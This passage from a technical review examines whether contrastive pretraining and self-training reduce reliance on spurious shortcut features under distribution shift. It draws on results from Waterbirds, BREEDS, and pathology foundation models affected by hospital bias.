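The experiments so far mostly add an artificial competing feature to each image. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used five standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. They first examined whether augmentation is more likely to disguise the core feature or the spurious one. For each pair of groups, such as water birds and land birds that both appear on land, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP representations to tell the groups apart, then tested it on augmented images. A high error rate suggests that augmentation makes the two groups hard to distinguish.

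On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups that shared a background but differed in bird type, and 11.2% for groups that shared a bird type but differed in background. The error was also higher for groups that differed only in class on the three other datasets measured, though the gap was small on MetaShift (16.3% against 13.6%), which contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Common augmentations therefore tended to obscure the class more than the shortcut.

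A simplified model links this to the representation. Take four equally large groups, formed by two classes and two shortcut values. Let $r$ be the probability that a positive pair stays within one group, $s$ that its views share only the shortcut, $v$ that they share only the class, and $o$ that they share neither. The representation then contains a shortcut feature and an invariant feature of sizes

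$$\sqrt{r+s-v-o} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{r+v-s-o}.$$

These follow the paper's proof because its main text swaps two of the symbols. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04, the sizes are 0.84 and 0.65. A maximum-margin source probe would favour the shortcut, even though all four groups were equally common during pretraining.

Hamidieh and colleagues tried three ways of resampling the pretraining data to rebalance the groups, and none improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets. Repeating images from the rare groups raised it by 4.1 points on CelebA, a dataset of faces, but lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines as the shortcut.

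Their alternative changes the encoder during pretraining. One view goes through the normal encoder and the other through a copy in which the smallest weights in the later layers are set to zero. Training makes the two outputs agree. The idea is that easily learned features tend to depend on the later layers, so the encoder has to find features that survive the pruning. They applied it to SimCLR and to SimSiam, which uses no negative pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

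| Dataset and shortcut | SimSiam | SimSiam with pruning | SimCLR | SimCLR with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: gender | 77.5% | 83.1% | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Coloured MNIST: digit colour | 80.7% | 83.1% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| MetaShift: indoors or outdoors | 42.3% | 79.6% | 45.5% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with lines: line colour | 43.4% | 61.4% | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Waterbirds: land or water | 48.3% | 56.3% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

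Pruning helped in every case, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The figures come from the best settings found. In the resampling comparison, the SimSiam baseline on Coloured MNIST was 75.4%, which differs from the baseline in the pruning comparison by more than the gain from pruning.

Shortcuts don't fully explain the low baselines. The probes were trained on balanced labels, and in the four-group model such a probe would classify perfectly because the class feature is still present. But SimSiam's average accuracy on Waterbirds, which has two classes, was only about 52%, so its representation barely encoded bird type. Hamidieh and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and left out colour distortion, the standard augmentation most likely to weaken the two colour shortcuts.

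Another test on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in which the surroundings strongly predict the object, gives weaker support. Hamidieh and colleagues measured accuracy with the object visible and with it greyed out. The pruning setting with the largest effect lowered these accuracies by 11.1 and 10.9 points respectively, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a shift from background to object. The setting with the smallest effect lowered them by 1.5 and 2.1 points.

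### Which premises differ from the amplification theorem?

These results are consistent with the theorem of Garg and colleagues, which assumes that augmentation disturbs the shortcut, that the unlabelled target data break the shortcut's link to the label, and that the encoder is linear. Changing two of these assumptions in Example 1 reverses the outcome. In the rows marked "intact" below, augmentation still rescales the invariant coordinates at random but multiplies every shortcut coordinate by 1/2. This keeps the shortcut's average size in the views the same but adds no noise to it.

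| Shortcut under augmentation | Unlabelled data | Ratio in $\phi_1$ | Ratio of a source probe using both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed | Source only | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Disturbed | Source and target | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Intact | Source only | 0 | 0 |
| Intact | Source and target | 0 | 0.36 |

When augmentation leaves the shortcut intact, the leading feature contains only the shortcut. With source data alone, the probe also ignores the invariant feature completely, because the shortcut predicts the invariant feature's value and only augmentation noise remains. Adding target data raises the probe's ratio to 0.36, more than three times the ratio of 0.11 in the source data. Unlabelled target images can therefore produce amplification even when augmentation does not alter the shortcut.

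Resampling is a weaker substitute for target data. Repeating rare images breaks the correlation without adding new examples, and discarding common ones leaves less training data. These limits may explain why Hamidieh and colleagues saw mixed results.

The 0.36 also depends on the encoder having enough outputs. In the target half of Example 1, the 20 shortcut coordinates vary independently, so an intact shortcut gives 20 directions with an eigenvalue of 1. The feature that separates the invariant direction from the shortcut has an eigenvalue of 0.81, so it ranks twenty-first. An encoder with 20 outputs or fewer would keep only the shortcut, much as the networks of Chen, Luo and Li kept only the random bits. If the shortcut coordinates moved together in the target at full strength, independently of the label, they would occupy a single output, and the encoder would need only two outputs to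 keep the invariant feature.

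## How is amplification tested in trained networks, and what has been found?

In the linear model, we know the invariant and shortcut directions and can compute the amplification ratio from the encoder. In a deep network trained on photographs, nobody knows either direction, so researchers infer the balance between the features from proxies, either how well classifiers perform on the representation or which images lie close together in it. Factors other than amplification also affect each proxy.

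### What the proxies detect

A target probe estimates how well a linear classifier can perform on the features, but it is a poor measure of their relative sizes, because with enough labels the classifier can undo any rescaling. A source probe is more sensitive to relative size because it tends to rely on the larger feature. The gap in accuracy between the two probes shows how much usable information the source probe misses.

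Example 1 shows how the two probes can give different results. In this example, a classifier with amplification ratio $r$ correctly labels a fraction $F(r\gamma/\sigma_{sp})$ of target inputs, where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying this formula to the ratios from the earlier sections gives the following accuracies on target data.

| Representation | Source probe's ratio | Source probe | Target probe | Gap |
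|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.11 | 52% | 100% | 48 points |
| Pretrained, all outputs | 0.60 | 62% | 100% | 38 points |
| Pretrained, $\phi_1$ only | 1.35 | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Pretraining with all outputs raises the source probe's accuracy by ten points and does not change the target probe's accuracy. If the encoder keeps only $\phi_1$, the gap between the two accuracies closes completely, partly because the encoder has discarded information that the target probe needs. A representation can therefore be worse even when the gap is small.

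When the data include labels for the shortcut, such as which hospital an image came from, researchers can train a probe to predict them from the encoder's features. High accuracy shows that the features contain this information, but a disease classifier may not use it. Low accuracy can mean that the encoder leaves out the shortcut or that it encodes very little of anything.

Worst-group accuracy tests reliance on shortcut features more directly, since a classifier that uses the background will fail on water birds photographed on land. But it also falls when the classifier is bad at recognising birds, and it depends heavily on how the classifier was trained.

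Nearest-neighbour indices count how many of an image's closest neighbours share its class and how many share its shortcut value, so they need no classifier. Features with large variance dominate the distances that determine the neighbours, so these indices come closest to comparing the features' weights. But they also depend on the number of neighbours and on the mix of classes and shortcut values in the dataset. In an exactly whitened representation, where every output has the same variance, they would largely reflect how many outputs each feature occupies.

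### Eight benchmarks with contrastive pretraining

Garg and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with a supervised baseline on eight benchmarks. Four come from BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and puts different subclasses in the source and the target. FMoW contains satellite images from different years. VisDA moves from synthetic renderings to real images, and OfficeHome from product pictures to art, clip art and everyday photographs. The last benchmark moves from CIFAR-10 to CINIC.

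All networks were ResNets, a standard family of image networks, and started from random weights. Garg and colleagues used 18-layer networks for BREEDS. They pretrained on pooled source and target images with SwAV, except on CIFAR-10, where they used SimCLR because SwAV's small crops suit larger images. They then trained the whole network on source labels and chose its settings using held-out source data. The table gives target accuracy, including results from an ablation that pretrained only on source images.

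| Benchmark | Supervised baseline | Contrastive, source images | Contrastive, source and target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (BREEDS) | 60.2% | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Nonliving26 (BREEDS) | 45.4% | 49.1% | 57.4% |
| Entity13 (BREEDS) | 68.6% | 71.5% | 76.9% |
| Entity30 (BREEDS) | 55.7% | 58.5% | 66.6% |
| FMoW | 56.5% | 53.9% | 61.5% |
| VisDA | 20.8% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| OfficeHome | 9.5% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
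| CIFAR-10 to CINIC | 74.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Average | 48.9% | 54.1% | 62.5% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main results give nearly the same averages, 48.9% for the baseline and 62.4% for contrastive pretraining. Pretraining on both domains helped on every benchmark, with gains ranging from 3.2 points on CINIC to 42.4 points on VisDA. Without VisDA, the average gain falls from 13.6 to 9.5 points.

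About three fifths of the average gain appeared only when pretraining included target images, but the share varied by dataset. On FMoW, pretraining on source images alone did worse than no pretraining, while on OfficeHome nearly all of the gain came from source images. Garg and colleagues conclude that the objective alone does not explain the benefit and that unlabelled target data matter. This agrees with their theory, in which the target data break the link between shortcut and label.

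Target images could also help by exposing the encoder to real photographs. An encoder pretrained only on VisDA's synthetic renderings may respond poorly to real textures and lighting, whether or not the renderings contain a shortcut. The ablation cannot separate this explanation from amplification.

Garg and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained both kinds of probe. Averaged over the benchmarks, target probes were about 14 points more accurate on encoders with contrastive pretraining than on those without it. Even on the contrastive features, source probes were still much less accurate than target probes. This gap is expected from the theorem, under which the shortcut stays in the representation. The main effect of self-training was to narrow this gap.

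The 14-point gain is harder to attribute to amplification. In the linear model, the target probe is already perfect on the raw inputs, so reweighting cannot improve it. A higher target-probe score in a trained network suggests that pretraining constructed features that supervised training did not, or made them much easier to extract from a limited number of labels, and the theorem covers neither effect.

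These results fit amplification, but they do not measure the ratio in the theorem. None of the eight comparisons includes a labeled shortcut or an estimate of how strongly an encoder responds to one. They also do not provide the relative amplification, which divides the amplification ratio by the ratio of the two signals in the source data and so requires the strength of both signals as well. In the BREEDS tests, a network that ignores the background entirely may still fail because it has never seen a subclass.

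### Shortcuts that predict the label perfectly

In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) used datasets in which the shortcut is known. They pretrained encoders with SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL, using only source images. For comparison, they trained supervised networks and autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing their input.

One dataset pairs handwritten digits with photographs of cars and planes, much like the images Zhao and colleagues used. Another shows coloured ovals, hearts and squares. Digit and photograph, like colour and shape, are perfectly correlated in the source data and randomly paired in the target data. Shi, Torr and colleagues report target-probe accuracy and linear head bias, the gap in accuracy between the target and source probes. We subtracted this gap from the target-probe accuracy to get the source-probe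 accuracies below. The self-supervised columns average the three methods.

| Task | Self-supervised, target probe | Self-supervised, source probe | Supervised, target probe | Supervised, source probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph beside a digit | 86.1% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Shape with a matching colour | 82.7% | 33.4% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | 89.8% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 79.4% |
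| Land use (FMoW, worst region) | 29.6% | 22.3% | 35.6% | 28.7% |

In the first two rows, the self-supervised encoders kept much of the information about the photograph and the shape, while the supervised networks kept almost none about the photograph and little about the shape. Yet with source labels, both kinds of network performed at chance (50% for two classes and 33.3% for three), so the better representation would not have helped a practitioner without target labels.

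Probes decoded the colour from the self-supervised representations with 100% accuracy, so the shortcut remained fully available. If pretraining strengthened the shape relative to the colour, the effect was far too small to help a source probe. This is consistent with the theorem, because the encoders never saw the target images, in which shape and colour varied separately. The result shows that pretraining can give a large advantage in target-probe accuracy without giving a source probe any advantage.

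Autoencoders also did well on the photographs, with a target-probe accuracy of 79.9%. They do not learn by matching positive pairs, so the amplification theorem's mechanism cannot explain this result. Shi, Torr and colleagues offer the broader explanation that supervised training does not reward learning a second feature once the first predicts the label, whereas an objective based on the input rewards retaining both. On the coloured shapes, however, autoencoders reached only 52.5%, far below the self-supervised average.

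The differences are smaller and less consistent on real data. The self-supervised methods led by three points on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, but on FMoW the supervised network's target accuracy was six points higher. Shi, Torr and colleagues still describe self-supervised learning as less sensitive to the shift on FMoW, because its accuracy fell by 9.1 points between source and target, compared with 37.7 for the supervised network. But these figures imply that the self-supervised encoders had much less accuracy to lose, since their source accuracy was 38.7% and the supervised network's was 73.3%.

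To strengthen the shortcut, the researchers removed images from Camelyon17 until the hospital perfectly predicted the label in the source data. Self-supervised learning's lead over supervised learning in target-probe accuracy grew to 7.5 points (80.9% against 73.4%), although autoencoders did best with 83.1%. The supervised result varied by about six points between runs. On FMoW, the same procedure moved self-supervised learning from six points behind to about one point ahead. These comparisons support the idea that unlabelled objectives help most when the shortcut is strong, but they don't show an advantage specific to contrastive learning.

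### Encoders pretrained on ImageNet

Many practitioners start from an existing encoder instead of pretraining on their own images. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared seven such encoders on five datasets, training 1,330 models. Two of the encoders, a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a set of patches), were pretrained with MoCo, a contrastive method. The study also included supervised encoders with the same architectures, pretrained on the same ImageNet images.

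The table shows results after training the whole network on each task with standard augmentation. The Waterbirds and FMoW figures are worst-group accuracies, the iWildCam figures are macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over species), and the other two rows give accuracy.

| Dataset | ResNet, supervised | ResNet, contrastive | Transformer, supervised | Transformer, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.7 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
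| FMoW | 34.9 | 36.4 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 85.5 | 90.9 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 34.5 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.2 | 47.7 | 47.5 |

With the ResNet, contrastive pretraining did better than supervised pretraining on all five datasets. With the transformer, it was clearly ahead only on Waterbirds, and it was 4.9 points behind on iWildCam. iWildCam tests camera-trap classifiers on new cameras, similar to the experiment by Beery and her co-authors. This design also tests something different from Garg and colleagues' design, because both encoders in each comparison were pretrained on ImageNet. The supervised encoder therefore learned from ImageNet's labels rather than the source labels that contain the shortcut.

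The Waterbirds result, which looks like the best evidence here for reduced reliance on a shortcut, depends on the last stage of training. Liu and colleagues were already balancing the four groups in each batch. When they switched to GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, the supervised transformer rose from 76.3% to 87.0% and the contrastive one from 84.7% to 86.7%. The contrastive model's 8.4-point lead became a 0.3-point deficit. The supervised encoder was evidently a good enough starting point, but ordinary training had not taken advantage of it.

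More labelled data also made a large difference. A supervised transformer pretrained on a version of ImageNet with 14 million images and almost 22,000 classes reached 88.5% on Waterbirds without GroupDRO, the best result with standard augmentation. Liu and colleagues suggest that finer labels reduce ambiguity about which features matter. For object recognition, they recommend using a supervised encoder pretrained on as much labelled data as possible, and considering self-supervised encoders when such data are limited.

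### Tissue and hospital in pathology models

Digital pathology provides a natural shortcut with reliable labels. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so an image carries traces of the hospital that produced it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows examples in which tissue from one hospital is much more purple than similar tissue from another. If the hospitals also treat different mixes of patients, these traces can predict the diagnosis.

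Researchers in this field increasingly use foundation models, which are large encoders pretrained for many later tasks. According to *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, several leading ones use DINOv2. This self-supervised method trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different views of an image, and to predict the representations of hidden patches. DINOv2 is related to the contrastive methods above but is not strictly contrastive, so the results apply to self-supervised pretraining more generally.

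De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index for these encoders. For each of $n$ image patches, it takes the $k$ nearest neighbours in the representation. If $B_i$ of the neighbours of patch $i$ share its biological class and $C_i$ come from the same hospital or other medical centre, the index is

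$$R_k = \frac{B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_n}{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}.$$

De Jong and colleagues used $k = 50$ and about 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres.

They interpret a value above 1 as biology dominating the centre. If the representation ignored the centre completely, some neighbours would still share a centre by chance, so the index would not approach infinity, as they say it would. With the combinations of cancer type and centre in their dataset, a representation organised only by cancer type would score about 4, and one organised only by centre would score about a quarter. Values near 1 are hard to interpret alone, because a representation with no information would score about 1, and so would one that placed each combination in its own tight cluster.

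Of the ten publicly available foundation models they evaluated, only Virchow2 scored above 1.

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy of decoding the centre | Accuracy of decoding cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 93.2% | 72.7% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |

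The decoding figures come from logistic regression, a linear probe, and for the two Virchow models they use the shorter of two available embeddings. Virchow2 has the highest index, yet a probe recovers the centre from it more accurately than from Virchow. The two measures rank these models differently because a feature can be easy to decode and still have little effect on distances. The centre was much harder to decode (69.2% accuracy) from a smaller model trained with MoCo v3 on a single tissue type. But that model also had the lowest accuracy for cancer type (48.6%), so its low centre accuracy does not indicate a better balance between the two.

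To test whether the centre affects predictions, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of nearest-neighbour classifiers on two cancer types with data from all five centres. If the centre did not matter, about one in five of the neighbours that voted for the wrong class would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the share was above 95% among the closest of these neighbours. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers got wrong for this reason, so the problem extends to classifiers that are not based on distance.

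*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach into a larger public benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). The version of the PathoROB paper published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026 reports robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models evaluated. For every model, linear probes could identify the source centre of most patches, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. Virchow2's representation separated normal tissue from tumours first and centres second.

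Scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses 25 neighbours instead of 50. A representation score also does not determine how a complete diagnostic system behaves. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whole-slide classifiers while increasing the correlation between centre and label, and found that their robustness also depended on how they combined patches into one prediction.

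The indices describe the balance in a finished model but not how pretraining changed it. Measuring amplification would require computing the same index for a suitable baseline, such as a supervised network trained on the same images. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compare twelve pathology foundation models with ResNets and find that the foundation models are consistently more robust and generalise better, although the benefit of larger models levels off. The two groups differ in too many respects to attribute these advantages to the pretraining objective.

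Further training that targets the shortcut can change the balance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that contrastive training aimed at stain and scanner differences raised the mean PathoROB index of every encoder tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Scores converged towards about 0.9, which appears to be close to the practical ceiling on PathoROB's scale. On de Jong and colleagues' original scale, 0.9 would mean that the centre still dominated. On one of the three datasets, the share of neighbours with the same biological class fell slightly for every encoder, so the index rose there because the centre's influence weakened, not because samples grouped more clearly by biology.

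## Why does some reliance on the shortcut remain, and can self-training remove it?

Unlike training against stain and scanner differences, self-training doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. It takes a classifier trained on source labels and trains it further on its own predictions for the target data. In the linear model of Garg and colleagues, this can remove almost all the reliance on the shortcut that remains after contrastive pretraining, but only if enough of the initial predictions are right.

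### Why a source probe keeps the shortcut

In the model's source data, the shortcut equals the label for every example, so a probe can use it without making errors on that data. The two learned features increase the probe's reliance on the shortcut. In Example 1, the invariant feature and the shortcut add up in $\phi_1$ and place the source classes at $\pm 2.72$. In $\phi_2$ they have opposite signs and contribute 2.44 and $-2.64$, so the source classes lie only 0.20 from zero. A maximum-margin probe weights each feature by how far apart it places the classes, so it gives $\phi_1$ about 13 times the weight of $\phi_2$.

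In the target, the shortcut no longer cancels the invariant feature, so $\phi_2$ separates the classes far better than $\phi_1$. The source probe puts very little weight on $\phi_2$, and that weight has the wrong sign. The unlabelled target inputs form two well-separated clusters along $\phi_2$, which is a clue to this mistake.

### Self-training step by step

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
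2. Apply it to the unlabelled target inputs and treat each prediction as a label, called a pseudolabel.
3. Adjust the classifier to fit the pseudolabels.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the adjusted classifier.

In the theory, the encoder $\Phi$ stays frozen and self-training changes only the linear classifier $h$. The pseudolabel is the sign of the classifier's output, so the exponential loss that Garg and colleagues use becomes

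$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}} \exp\left(-\lvert h^\top \Phi x \rvert\right).$$

After each gradient step, $h$ is rescaled to length 1, so the classifier cannot lower the loss by making all its weights larger. The loss can fall only if $h$ turns towards directions in which the target outputs lie further from zero.

This loss doesn't use the true labels, so self-training can reinforce a mistake as easily as a correct rule. Fitting the pseudolabels makes the classifier rely more on whichever feature determines most of them, whether that is the animal or the background.

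### Starting from the supervised baseline

The supervised baseline in the linear model weights the invariant direction and the shortcut direction in the ratio $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{d_{sp}}$. Garg and colleagues prove two results about self-training from this starting point, in their Theorem 9:

- If $\sigma_{sp} \ge 1$ and $\gamma \le 1/(2\sqrt{\sigma_{sp}})$, the classifier converges to the shortcut alone, and target accuracy falls to 50%.
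- If $\gamma \ge \sigma_{sp}$, it converges to the invariant feature alone, and target accuracy reaches 100%.

The informal version, Theorem 2, states the first condition with $\sigma_{sp}$ instead of its square root and with a strict inequality. In Example 1, $\sigma_{sp} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ lie exactly on the boundary, so the formal theorem implies failure but the informal one does not apply. Neither version covers cases between the two conditions, such as $\gamma = 0.7$ with $\sigma_{sp} = 1$.

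Target inputs typically lie a distance $\gamma$ from zero along the invariant direction and about $\sigma_{sp}$ from zero along the shortcut direction. When a classifier relies almost entirely on the shortcut and $\sigma_{sp}$ is larger than $\gamma$, relying on the shortcut even more can move its outputs further from zero. When $\gamma$ is larger, any small weight on the invariant feature grows.

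In simulations by Garg and colleagues, self-training from the baseline went abruptly from failing to producing a nearly perfect classifier as $\gamma/\sigma_{sp}$ rose past a threshold. Contrastive pretraining without self-training improved gradually as the ratio rose. Combining the two made the threshold much lower.

### Starting from contrastive features

By Theorem 7 (stated formally as Theorem 16), self-training that starts from the source probe on contrastive features reaches a target accuracy of at least $F(r_2\gamma/\sigma_{sp})$, where $r_2$ is the size of the amplification ratio in $\phi_2$ and $F$ is the normal distribution function from the previous section. With the exact ratio of 8.25 from Example 1, this bound would exceed 99.99%.

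However, Example 1 does not meet the theorem's conditions. Define $K_1 = \gamma\sqrt{d_{sp}}$ and $K_2 = \sigma_{sp}/\sqrt{d_{sp}}$, the quantities held fixed in the amplification theorem. Theorem 7 requires

$$d_{sp} \le K_1^2 K_2^{2/3}.$$

In Example 1, $K_1^2 = 5$ and $K_2^2 = 0.05$, so the right-hand side limits $d_{sp}$ to about 1.8, but $d_{sp}$ is 20. An appendix remark includes a further factor that raises the limit to 9.6, which is still below 20. The formal theorem instead sets a minimum for $\gamma^2/\sigma_{sp}$ that depends on the weights in $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. With the features scaled to satisfy the whitening constraint, that minimum is 0.38, and Example 1 is below it at 0.25.

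The theorem's requirements may also be incompatible for some values of the constants. Like the amplification theorem, it assumes that $\sigma_{sp}$ is large, and with $K_1$ and $K_2$ fixed, a larger $\sigma_{sp}$ means more shortcut coordinates. But the new condition limits the number of shortcut coordinates.

Yet Garg and colleagues' simulation of Example 1 reached nearly perfect target accuracy. This does not contradict the theorem, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. We can check the example directly by following the loss as the classifier turns, assuming unlimited data, small steps and the theorem's choice of $w^\star$. Garg and colleagues do not report the figures from this check.

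| Self-training in Example 1 | Raw inputs | Contrastive features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pseudolabels at the start | 52% | 62% |
| Correct pseudolabels needed to succeed | 92% | 58% |
| Target accuracy at the end | 50% | Almost 100% |

Pretraining improves the starting classifier by ten points, but it helps more by lowering the pseudolabel accuracy required for self-training to work. On the raw inputs, a classifier that began with 62% of its pseudolabels correct would still drift towards the shortcut. On the contrastive features, the outputs furthest from zero come from $\phi_2$, which is mostly invariant. A modest majority of correct pseudolabels is enough to give the weight on $\phi_2$ the right sign, after which that weight grows. Example 1 clears the threshold by only about three points, so a slightly less accurate starting classifier could reverse the result.

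Self-training does not remove the shortcut completely here. The final classifier's amplification ratio has a magnitude of about 11.3, and its small negative weight on the shortcut is too small to cause many errors. Self-training also depends on the encoder having kept $\phi_2$. If the encoder outputs only $\phi_1$, the classifier has no other direction to turn towards, and accuracy stays at 75%.

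### Results on real images

Garg and colleagues tested the combination on the eight benchmarks from the previous section, using FixMatch for self-training. FixMatch is more conservative than the procedure in the theory. It takes a pseudolabel from a mildly altered view of an image and trains the network to predict that label from a strongly altered view. It uses only confident predictions and continues to train on the source labels. The table gives target accuracy from the paper's main results, which differ slightly from the appendix figures used earlier.

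| Benchmark | Self-training alone | Contrastive pretraining alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 71.3% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| Nonliving26 | 56.8% | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Entity13 | 77.9% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| Entity30 | 66.4% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| FMoW | 56.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VisDA | 38.0% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| OfficeHome | 10.5% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC | 78.2% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Average | 57.0% | 62.4% | 67.6% |

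The combination did best on all eight benchmarks. Garg and colleagues describe the gain over the better single method as 3–8%, which holds for every benchmark except CINIC, where the gain was 1.8 points.

The results for self-training alone fit the theory less well. On FMoW and OfficeHome, self-training improved on the supervised baseline by at most one point, as one might expect from a poor start. On VisDA the baseline was also poor, at 20.9%, yet self-training reached 38.0%. The theory's sharp division between success and failure applies to two classes and a simple update. With many classes, FixMatch can start with the images the network is confident about and improve from there.

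Target images help in both pretraining and self-training. When Garg and colleagues pretrained only on source images and then self-trained, average accuracy was 60.4%, about seven points lower than when they also included target images in pretraining. On VisDA, accuracy was 42.7% instead of 70.1%. Self-training therefore did not make up for leaving target images out of pretraining.

Self-training added little when there was no distribution shift. In the semi-supervised setting, with 10% of the labels, it raised average accuracy from 79.3% after contrastive pretraining alone to 80.1%. Some tasks left little room for improvement, such as VisDA at 97.7%, but self-training also added only 0.2 points on OfficeHome, where accuracy was just under 50%. This supports the explanation by Garg and colleagues that self-training mainly corrects weights chosen on the wrong distribution. When the labels come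 from the right distribution, the probe already learns from them which features to use, even if there are few of them.

### Updating the whole network

The theory assumes the encoder stays frozen during self-training, but practitioners usually update the whole network. Garg and colleagues tried this with a nonlinear encoder on data from their simplified model. Without safeguards, target accuracy fell below the contrastive classifier's, by more than 10 points according to the main text and more than 7 according to the appendix. They attribute the drop to overfitting. A flexible network can memorise confident but wrong pseudolabels on a finite set of target inputs, which can strengthen the shortcut in its features.

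They then added the safeguards in FixMatch: the confidence threshold, the different views for labelling and training, and continued training on source labels. The combination now beat the contrastive classifier by more than 20 points. Because they added all three safeguards together, we can't tell from this experiment which matters most.

Updating the encoder can also improve the features themselves. Without a shift, Garg and colleagues found that self-training helped substantially when contrastive pretraining had been stopped too early, but the benefit was negligible when pretraining had run to convergence. They leave open whether self-training and contrastive pretraining contribute differently to feature learning when both can change the encoder.

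### Transfer through connections between domains

A different theory explains how contrastive pretraining can transfer to a new domain without amplifying one feature over another. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones et al., 2022) treats inputs as points in a graph, where the strength of the link between two inputs is the probability that they arise as two augmentations of the same original. For example, a tight crop of a clock photograph may resemble a crop of a clock sketch, which links the two domains.

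Suppose the task is to tell clocks from butterflies, with labelled sketches as the source and unlabelled photographs as the target. Let $\rho$ be the link strength within the same class and domain, $\alpha$ the strength between domains for the same class, $\beta$ the strength between classes in the same domain, and $\delta$ the strength when both class and domain differ. With one point for each combination of class and domain, four features are possible. The last column uses $\rho = 0.60$, $\alpha = 0.20$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

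| Feature | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\rho + \alpha + \beta + \delta$ | 1.00 |
| Class | $\rho + \alpha - \beta - \delta$ | 0.60 |
| Domain | $\rho + \beta - \alpha - \delta$ | 0.50 |
| Class, with its sign reversed in one domain | $\rho + \delta - \alpha - \beta$ | 0.30 |

An encoder with three outputs keeps the three largest. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both exceed $\delta$, it drops the reversed feature and keeps class and domain as separate directions. A classifier trained on sketches then uses the class direction, which also works for photographs. If $\alpha < \delta < \beta$, the encoder drops the class feature and keeps the reversed one, so the classifier mislabels every photograph.

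Shen and colleagues extend this to $r$ classes, with $n$ inputs for each combination of class and domain and links drawn at random. Their Theorem 1 assumes that $\rho$ is larger than $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that both are larger than $\delta$. Under this assumption, if a linear classifier is trained on source labels using $r+1$ learned features, then with high probability its target error falls in proportion to $1/n$. A second linear classifier can separate the domains almost perfectly, so transfer does not require the domains to have similar representations.

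Their experiments are consistent with this last point. On DomainNet, a classifier predicted the domain with 8% error from contrastive features and 14% error from features trained to hide the domain, but the two methods had similar target accuracy, at 44.9% and 45.8%.

Shen and colleagues estimated link strengths by training classifiers to tell which of two class-domain combinations an augmented image came from, and used the error rate as a measure of overlap. On DomainNet, the error was 27.4% when only the domain differed, 32.9% when only the class differed, and 25.1% when both did. This order is what the theorem requires, although 27.4% and 25.1% are close.

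They then predicted target accuracy, relative to the worst source for each target, from the ratios $\alpha/\delta$ and $\beta/\delta$. The fit explained 78% of the variance across 12 pairs of domains, which is suggestive at best with so few points and two fitted exponents. The exponent on $\alpha/\delta$ is 14.9, so a 5% increase in that ratio doubles the prediction, and small errors in the estimated links would change the prediction a lot.

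A pruning experiment gives stronger evidence, because it changes the links directly. Shen and colleagues pretrained on only those Living17 images whose domain was easiest to identify, which removed the images most likely to bridge the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

### Does the classifier transfer perfectly?

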